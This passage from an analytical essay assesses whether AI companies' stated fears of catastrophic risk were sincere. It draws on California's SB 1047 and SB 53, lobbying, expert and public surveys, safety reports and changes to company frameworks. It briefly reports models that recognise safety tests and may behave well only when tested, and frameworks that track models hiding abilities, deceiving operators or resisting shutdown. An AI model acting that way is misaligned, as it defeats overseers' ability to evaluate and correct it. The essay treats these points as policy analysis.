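Wiener was right about the safety work itself, so a firm that meant to keep its promises would find it hard to argue that testing and publishing a protocol were too burdensome. Anthropic (2024) told legislators in July that its own framework had been a "reasonable burden" for a company able to train a covered model.

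### Anthropic's amendments and qualified support

In that letter, Anthropic refused to support the bill as it stood. It objected most to letting the state penalise companies for inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own framework, and they found many ambiguities when they first tried to apply it to a product. Anthropic thought officials with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions.

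Anthropic proposed that companies write their own protocols and be honest about them. If a catastrophe happened partly because a protocol was poor, the developer would share liability, even if a terrorist had misused the model. Anthropic conceded that no court would hold a laptop maker responsible for an attack that someone planned on a laptop. But it argued that AI developers have a duty to try to train their models to refuse to help with attacks, because such training is possible.

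The legislature accepted much of this. It dropped a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division, narrowed the penalties, and made the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether the company had taken reasonable care. It rejected Anthropic's requests to allow 15 days instead of 72 hours for reporting incidents, to narrow whistleblower protections, and to spare cloud companies from having to check the identity of customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

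On 21 August, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that the company was not certain. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years. It thought the federal government might in theory be better placed to deal with such risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

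Anthropic's support is moderately good evidence that it believed its warnings, because it backed a binding rule that carried liability when the governor might still have signed or vetoed the bill. But Anthropic had first helped to weaken the bill, and it already had the kind of protocol the bill required, so compliance would probably have cost it less than it would have cost competitors without one.

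### OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to Wiener on the same day. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on safe development, but argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were national security matters that federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It said that states competing for the few available specialists would weaken everyone's efforts, and warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

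Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to enforcement by the attorney general and a new state board. But it never called any safety duty too strict, and it suggested no amendments in the letter. Wiener called the threat that companies would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it had its headquarters. OpenAI also quoted a member of Congress's concern that companies might not release models in California, and Wiener had a weaker answer to that.

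The former OpenAI researchers William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose main charge was that the company opposed duties it had already accepted, also alleged that Microsoft had deployed an OpenAI model to users in India in 2022 in breach of OpenAI's safety procedures. Kokotajlo told The Markup that SB 1047 would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the pair's "mischaracterization of our position", as reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. The company also repeated its case for federal rules, but its reply did not address their main charge.

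Google wrote that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, criticised the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

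Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, so it cannot control what people do with their copies. The final bill partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to have a way to shut down only the copies they controlled. But Meta would still have had to take reasonable care that cheaply modified versions of its models did not pose an unreasonable risk. That duty is much easier to meet for a company that sells access through its own servers. Meta therefore had a sound commercial reason to oppose the bill, regardless of its leaders' views about extinction.

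Ion Stoica, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that if California's bill passed, open models from abroad, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but DeepSeek still released its powerful open models within four months. The bill was evidently not the main obstacle to American leadership in open models.

Some opponents criticised provisions that legislators had already softened. On 6 September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and other business groups told Newsom that SB 1047 demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and imposed liability "regardless of culpability". Earlier drafts had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, but the final bill required only reasonable care. In a separate letter to Newsom, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the requirements premature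 and said they duplicated federal efforts.

Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have had to comply, instead supported the bill. On 26 August he wrote that it was "a tough call", but that California should "probably pass" the bill because of AI's risk to the public, as Fortune (2024) reported. Posting on social media takes little effort, and xAI's main competitors would have faced the same duties. But endorsing a specific bill shortly before the final votes committed him to more than a general call for regulation would have.

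### Was a state the wrong place to regulate?

Nearly everyone involved would have preferred a federal law. Wiener agreed that Congress should ideally handle the issue, and his bill did not apply where federal law pre-empted it. The dispute was over what California should do while there was no federal law.

OpenAI named three federal bills that it supported:

- The Future of AI Innovation Act would have given Congress's backing to the US AI Safety Institute.
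- The CREATE AI Act would have widened access to the computing and data that AI researchers need.
- The National Science Foundation AI Education Act would have trained more people to work with AI.

They could have been good laws, but they were not substitutes for SB 1047, because none of them would have required OpenAI to test a model, publish a protocol or report an incident.

OpenAI also praised President Biden's executive order, which required companies to share the results of safety tests on very large models. The order was the closest federal equivalent to SB 1047, but a president can revoke an executive order without Congress. Wiener had cited the Republican Party's 2024 platform, which promised to repeal the order, as a reason to pass a state law. President Trump revoked the order five months after OpenAI sent its letter.

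OpenAI's argument about federal expertise was reasonable, but it would have been much more convincing if the company had also backed a federal bill with comparable duties.

### The governor's reasons

In his veto message of 29 September, Newsom (2024) did not accept that California had to wait for the federal government. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

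Newsom objected mainly to the bill's threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. The bill also took no account of whether someone used a model for critical decisions or for something trivial. He wanted rules based on evidence about what models could do.

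Newsom's objection to size limits was not decisive, since a year after vetoing SB 1047 he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047's stricter duties are a more likely reason for the veto. His objection did have some merit, because a small model trained on biological data could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

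### The attempt to suspend state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Republican senators then tied the pause to federal money for broadband. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz but soon withdrew her support.

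The Senate then voted 99–1 to remove the pause. The idea had more support than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost. Much of the opposition concerned children, artists and consumers, so the vote is weak evidence of how worried senators were about catastrophe.

Microsoft and Meta had made the pause on state AI laws a priority, although it would have suspended state rules without putting any federal safety duties in their place. A company that only wanted one national standard instead of fifty had reason to ask for that standard first. Amodei publicly opposed the pause as too blunt and called for a federal transparency law. The pause would have blocked the kind of legislation that his company, Anthropic, was about to support in California.

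### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of academics and other experts to recommend a better approach. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener used their recommendations in SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor".

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | 10²⁶ operations; the fullest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
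| Harm covered | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million in most cases | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required of the largest developers |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
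| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of computing costs, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |

Legislators made many of these cuts while the bill was under debate. To satisfy opponents, they dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The new maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company large enough to have the fullest duties. SB 53 still goes further than the voluntary promises because it requires developers to report serious incidents to the state, protects employees who report dangers and sets penalties for violations. The largest developers must also regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including the risk that a model evades human oversight.

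Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. Anthropic (2025) still preferred federal rules, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The bill included several things Anthropic had requested in 2024, such as 15 days to report most incidents and no new regulator. But it lacked the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had then considered central. Anthropic had warned Newsom that year that, with transparency alone, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices". It supported SB 53 more clearly than it had supported SB 1047, which would have required much more of it.

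In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) instead asked Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's requirements if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the EU's code of practice. The EU code was a serious alternative because it helps firms meet binding duties, but a federal agreement was not. Companies entered into federal agreements voluntarily and could negotiate the terms, so OpenAI's proposal could have let a voluntary commitment replace a legal duty.

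OpenAI also asked California to spare start-ups from rules designed for large companies. By September, SB 53's main duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wanted more amendments. Some of these groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

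Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) it was "confident in our compliance". The dispute illustrates why a binding rule is useful even with small penalties, since a company that departs from its published framework now risks a legal case as well as bad publicity.

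### New York and the executive order

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The agreed version dropped the ban on release and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, created an office to oversee developers, and set a starting date of 1 January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result and repeated their calls for a federal law. By then, state rules posed much less risk to the firms than SB 1047 had.

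Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after President Trump issued an executive order on state AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list those it considered too burdensome. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Pre-emption requires an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law conflicts with existing federal law, so SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order.

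### Pre-emption with federal duties attached

In 2026, members of Congress began to offer binding federal rules in return for pre-empting state AI laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June, as described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

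The 269-page draft also proposed twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California had dropped a much lighter audit requirement from SB 53 the year before. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze on state laws. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

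In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. This power to block models is stronger than anything in SB 1047 and closer to the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills in Congress to regulate AI or help it grow.

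These drafts make it easier to test whether companies object only to a patchwork of state laws. In 2024 Congress had no serious equivalent to SB 1047, so a company could support federal regulation without supporting any particular duty. A company that still wants pre-emption but opposes the federal duties attached to it must object to more than the patchwork.

### Lobbying and campaign spending

Companies that lobby the US government must disclose their spending every quarter. The table gives approximate yearly totals from those disclosures, in millions of dollars.

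| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.4 | 26.3 |

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $0.6 million in 2024 to about $5 million in 2025. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on. Nvidia was fighting limits on chip exports, and Meta also faced proposals on child safety and competition. Federal disclosures leave out lobbying in Sacramento, so they do not show what anyone spent on SB 1047.

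Political committees have raised much larger sums. Leading the Future, which opposes strict state AI laws, reported raising about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. By February 2026, Meta had committed about $65 million to its own committees, which also oppose strict state rules. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Public First Action was also raising money from other donors.

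Spending on this scale shows that the donors think a great deal depends on AI policy. Suppose a company spends $3 million to make a rule 1 percentage point less likely to pass. The spending is worthwhile only if the rule would cost the company at least $300 million:

$3 million ÷ 0.01 = $300 million

If the same money lowers the chance by 10 percentage points, a rule that would cost the company $30 million is enough to justify the spending. Outsiders rarely know how much difference lobbying makes, so they can't infer from a company's spending how much it expects a rule to cost. The steep rise in spending after 2023 still fits the strategic account, in which companies put more effort into politics as binding rules become more likely.

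The amounts spent are much weaker evidence of what anyone believes. A company might spend $3 million against a safety law because it thinks AI is harmless, or because it fears a catastrophe but doesn't think the law would prevent one. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic spent almost the same amount on federal lobbying, though Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and OpenAI asked California to accept voluntary agreements instead.

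## Whether experts and the firms' own conduct show a fall in concern

There is little sign that concern about AI fell between 2023 and 2025 among people who were neither selling models nor fighting legislation. It should have fallen among them too if AI had come to look less dangerous. Few surveys asked similar people the same question at both ends of the period, but the closest comparisons show concern holding steady or rising. The firms' conduct is more mixed. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to models that might help someone make a biological weapon, but both had also given themselves more room to relax their standards if competitors did.

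### AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 with almost identical questions. One asks how likely AI is to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In the summer of 2022, the median answer was 5 per cent among the 149 people who received that version of the question. In October 2023, the median was still 5 per cent, among 1,321 people, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

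Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Together they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 738 respondents in 2022 had estimated. Between 38 and 51 per cent of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

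The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore made researchers expect powerful AI sooner, but did not make them think it less dangerous. The survey took place in October 2023, only five months after Altman proposed licensing to the Senate, so it can't show what researchers thought in 2025. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

Some researchers distrust the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of them assumed an existential threat. Wording does affect the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public in 2023 for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When it asked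 for odds of "1 in X", the median was roughly 1 in 15 million. The researchers' 5 per cent figure is therefore a poor measure of how likely they think extinction is. It is more useful for comparing years, since a bias from the wording should affect each survey in much the same way.

The survey may also overstate concern if frightened researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that 15 per cent of those invited took part. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI had the same 5 per cent median as everyone else. The median was at least 5 per cent among researchers in both industry and academia, so the result does not depend on people whose employers sell AI.

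*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey, found instead that the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. The two surveys measured different things, since a person can think often about AI's social effects without knowing the technical arguments about safety. If knowledge does increase concern, the average researcher may be less concerned than a well-informed one would be. But the link may also arise because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its dangers.

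In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation reports that existential threats did not dominate the answers. This is compatible with the AI Impacts result, because someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of extinction may still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. The UCL survey's response rate was only 4 per cent, according to AI Impacts.

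In the same survey, 40 per cent said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent said it should, Tech Brew (2025) reported. By November 2026, more than half of AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). Favouring a slowdown is a stronger position than opposing maximum speed, so the later result may point to a rise in concern. But the surveys had different questions and respondents, and neither included a question about how likely a catastrophe was.

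### Forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, it asked them how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a ten-level scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9.

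*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares two surveys in which the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated the size of AI's effects, good or bad. Both groups' mean ratings rose slightly, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In the later survey, 57.5 per cent of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. The ratings do not support the idea that experts had come to see AI as a more ordinary technology.

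A few weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophes. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period.

| Speed of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes an older forecast of the same kind of catastrophe, from a tournament the institute ran from June to October 2022. The median AI specialist put the chance by 2100 at 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2 per cent. The experts of 2026 gave no overall figure, but it would probably lie between their 2 per cent for slow progress and their 10 per cent for rapid progress, which would be lower than the specialists'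 12 per cent in 2022.

This is the closest thing to a measured fall in expert concern, but the evidence is weak. Many of the 2022 specialists already worked on existential risk, while the later panel was much broader, so the change in who answered could easily account for a difference of this size.

The experts of 2026 thought smaller disasters were more likely. They saw a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70 per cent, and the public's median was 35 per cent.

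### The public

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who said it did was 38 per cent in December 2022, 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, 51 per cent in August 2024 and 50 per cent in June 2025. Public concern jumped after ChatGPT appeared, then stayed about the same while firms and governments changed their message. But the question is about daily life, so respondents may have been thinking of jobs or privacy.

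Polls that mention extinction find widespread concern but don't form a series that could show a trend. In October 2025, 53 per cent of 1,770 American adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In September 2026, the research firm Public First offered 2,064 adults a different set of answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent called that outcome almost certain, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. These add up to 63 per cent, but the difference from YouGov's 53 per cent is not evidence that concern rose, because someone who sees a "moderate risk" may not think the outcome "likely".

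*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five other 2026 polls, in which between 55 and 77 per cent of respondents wanted AI to slow down or thought it was moving too fast. One of these, by AP-NORC, also found that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

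Public First also asked about the motives of AI leaders who warned of human extinction. About half of respondents thought the leaders believed what they were saying, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Respondents have no special insight into what executives believe, so this measures the leaders' credibility, not their sincerity.

### The International AI Safety Reports

Unlike expert surveys, which record guesses, the International AI Safety Reports review evidence. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February 2026, thirteen months after the first.

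| Risk | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Models could give detailed instructions for making known agents, but their practical help to an attacker was uncertain | Several firms could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices, and added safeguards |
| Cyberattacks | Models could do simple and moderately difficult tasks, and state-backed groups were exploring their use | More evidence that criminals and state-linked groups used AI in real attacks |
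| Loss of control | Existing systems lacked the necessary abilities, and experts disagreed about the future | Existing systems still lacked them but were improving, and more models could tell a test from real use |

The account of biological and cyber risks became more serious. The basic judgement about loss of control stayed the same, but the evidence behind it became less reliable. A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test, so Bengio and colleagues warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

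Counting pages would exaggerate the change, because the second edition left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, so catastrophic risks take up more of it. The reports give no overall probability of catastrophe. Much of the evidence on weapons and hacking comes from the firms' own tests and security teams, which could have reasons to make a model sound powerful or its maker sound careful. The firms reviewed drafts of the 2026 edition, but the independent writers had full control of the text.

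Bengio and colleagues cautioned policymakers that making rules too early can entrench measures that don't work, but they also wrote that waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed.

### Letters and departures

People inside the firms see unreleased models that outside experts don't, and many own shares that strict rules might make less valuable. Their warnings are therefore harder to dismiss as uninformed or self-interested.

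On 9 September 2024, while California's governor was deciding whether to sign SB 1047, around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported the bill. They said the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for firms to test for these risks, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. So they disagreed with their employers' public position on both the rule and the danger.

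Some signatories risked little by signing. Anthropic had already given the bill qualified support, and the head of legal at xAI, who also signed, worked for Elon Musk, who had endorsed it. Current staff of OpenAI, Google and Meta were contradicting their employers, so their signatures are stronger evidence of concern. But most of the four companies' many thousands of employees did not sign. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), though it called for tools to slow AI development in future rather than for a specific law.

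OpenAI's safety teams had begun to lose people well before the SB 1047 letter. In July 2023 the company set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than humans, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. Keeping that promise would have been good evidence of concern, because the firm could have used the same chips to develop or run products. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received its full share. That month both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic.

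Other staff followed. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had once worked on AGI safety and that around 16 remained. In October, Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI disbanded his team, which had advised on readiness for AGI. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either.

Resignations come from the most worried staff. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event where this kind of selection had a large effect. The organisers asked the audience almost the same extinction question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. The median answer before the event was around 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' figure, largely because people who worry about AI are more likely to attend a talk on it.

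The departures are therefore weak evidence of how worried the average employee was, and better evidence of how OpenAI used its resources. The broken promise on computing power is evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of the danger. It suggests that OpenAI became less willing to commit resources to long-term safety within a year of its most alarming public statements. A decline in concern is only one possible reason, because ChatGPT's growth had also made computing power scarcer and more profitable.

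### Private records

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has made public some of the founders' private messages. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He added that they would "aggressively support all regulation". In 2017, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they feared an "AGI dictatorship" if one person gained control of the technology.

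These emails are good evidence that OpenAI's founders discussed great dangers in private when they had little to gain from it. Like Altman's 2015 blog post, they count against the idea that he invented his fear in 2023. They also show that the argument about rivals is as old as the company. But they were written too early to show whether Altman's private view changed between 2023 and 2025.

In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever confirmed that he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever was trying to remove Altman at the time, and the accusation was not about AI risk, but it is still a reason to rely more on OpenAI's actions than on Altman's statements.

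In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but expressed fear in private (quoted in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?*, 2026). After he resigned, a colleague publicly put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 per cent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). If Coxon is right, the executives sounded calmer in public but were no less concerned. However, this is one person's account, and he did not name the executives.

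### What the firms added to their safety frameworks and removed

A safety framework can be credible evidence that a firm is concerned about AI risk if it makes the firm delay or restrict a product it would otherwise sell. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. All three firms have since revised their frameworks.

| Firm | Added | Removed or loosened |
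|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | AI self-improvement as a main category; research on models that hide their abilities or evade safeguards | Persuasion as a tracked risk; nuclear and radiological risks became research topics only |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A threshold for AI that automates AI research; regular public risk reports | Protection of its models against some insiders (2025); the promise to halt training on its own if safeguards fell short (2026) |
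| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | AI that deceives its operators or resists shutdown; harmful manipulation | Adoption of its safety measures may depend on whether other firms adopt similar ones |

The additions mostly concern loss of control, the part of catastrophic risk that a firm would be expected to drop if it had decided the fears of 2023 were science fiction. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own, so OpenAI's removal is unlikely to reflect a general finding that the risk was small.

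All three firms also tied their own caution to that of their competitors. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to relax its precautions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI. The 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. In that case, it promised to admit the danger openly and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone, arguing that a pause by one firm would not help if its rivals carried on.

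OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it won't meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

A calculation shows why such clauses worry critics. Suppose two firms each promise that their next model will be at most 10 per cent more dangerous than the most dangerous model on the market, which scores 100. One releases a model that scores 110, the other then releases one that scores 121, and they continue in turn. After ten releases the score is:

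100 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 259

The danger has more than doubled without anyone breaking a promise. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

### Studies that score the frameworks

The first safety frameworks were vague, so vagueness in later ones does not prove that concern fell after 2023. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) reviewed criticisms of the original three frameworks. OpenAI's relied on phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which readers could interpret differently. Anthropic was still working out its highest danger thresholds. Outsiders had no reliable way to verify whether any of the firms had kept its commitments.

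*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve firms against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. The firms could have promised much more without devising new measures, since a firm that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

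Every firm scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits. Stelling and colleagues also found that some firms had weakened commitments without clearly justifying the change, and that several measured risk relative to their competitors.

These scores measure firms' written policies, which may be better or worse than their practice. Nuclear power is also a demanding standard for an industry that began writing such policies in 2023. And because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise against precise commitments even at a firm whose leaders are as worried as ever.

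*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) classifies each clause of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether it demands, requests, encourages or allows an action. It found that OpenAI requested some evaluations but demanded none. OpenAI's chief executive may reject the safety group's recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.

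Some of their results follow from their method. A voluntary policy can hardly "demand" anything in their sense, because the firm can always change it. They criticise OpenAI for systematically evaluating risks in only 3 of 24 categories, but most of the other 21 cover harms such as bias, privacy and inequality, which are not catastrophic risks. They object that OpenAI encourages the release of models with a "medium" ability to enable severe harm, but the 2023 version also allowed this. Their point about the chief executive is stronger, because a promise that one person can set aside gives little reason for trust until he has kept it against his own interests.

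### The biological safeguards of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to act on their frameworks in 2025. On 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block dangerous answers. On 17 July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as its first product with "high" biological capability and switched on similar safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had no definite evidence that its product could help a novice cause severe harm, and it described the step as a precaution.

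When Anthropic tested an early version of its filters, they increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 per cent and blocked slightly more harmless requests. No federal rule required Anthropic or OpenAI to add such safeguards. OpenAI added its own ten weeks after Altman told the Senate that prior government approval would be disastrous, so a firm could oppose a rule and still take seriously the danger it was meant to prevent.

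But neither firm kept its model off the market, which would have cost far more. Filters also protect a company from lawsuits and scandal if someone uses its model in an attack, and the EU's duties on general-purpose models were due to begin in August. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, dropping the requirement to withstand some employees with access to its systems. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to assess some new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

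The safeguards are therefore moderately strong evidence that both firms still took biological misuse seriously in 2025. They are weaker evidence that the firms took loss of control seriously, a risk for which no firm had an equally developed remedy.

### Which part of the belief fell

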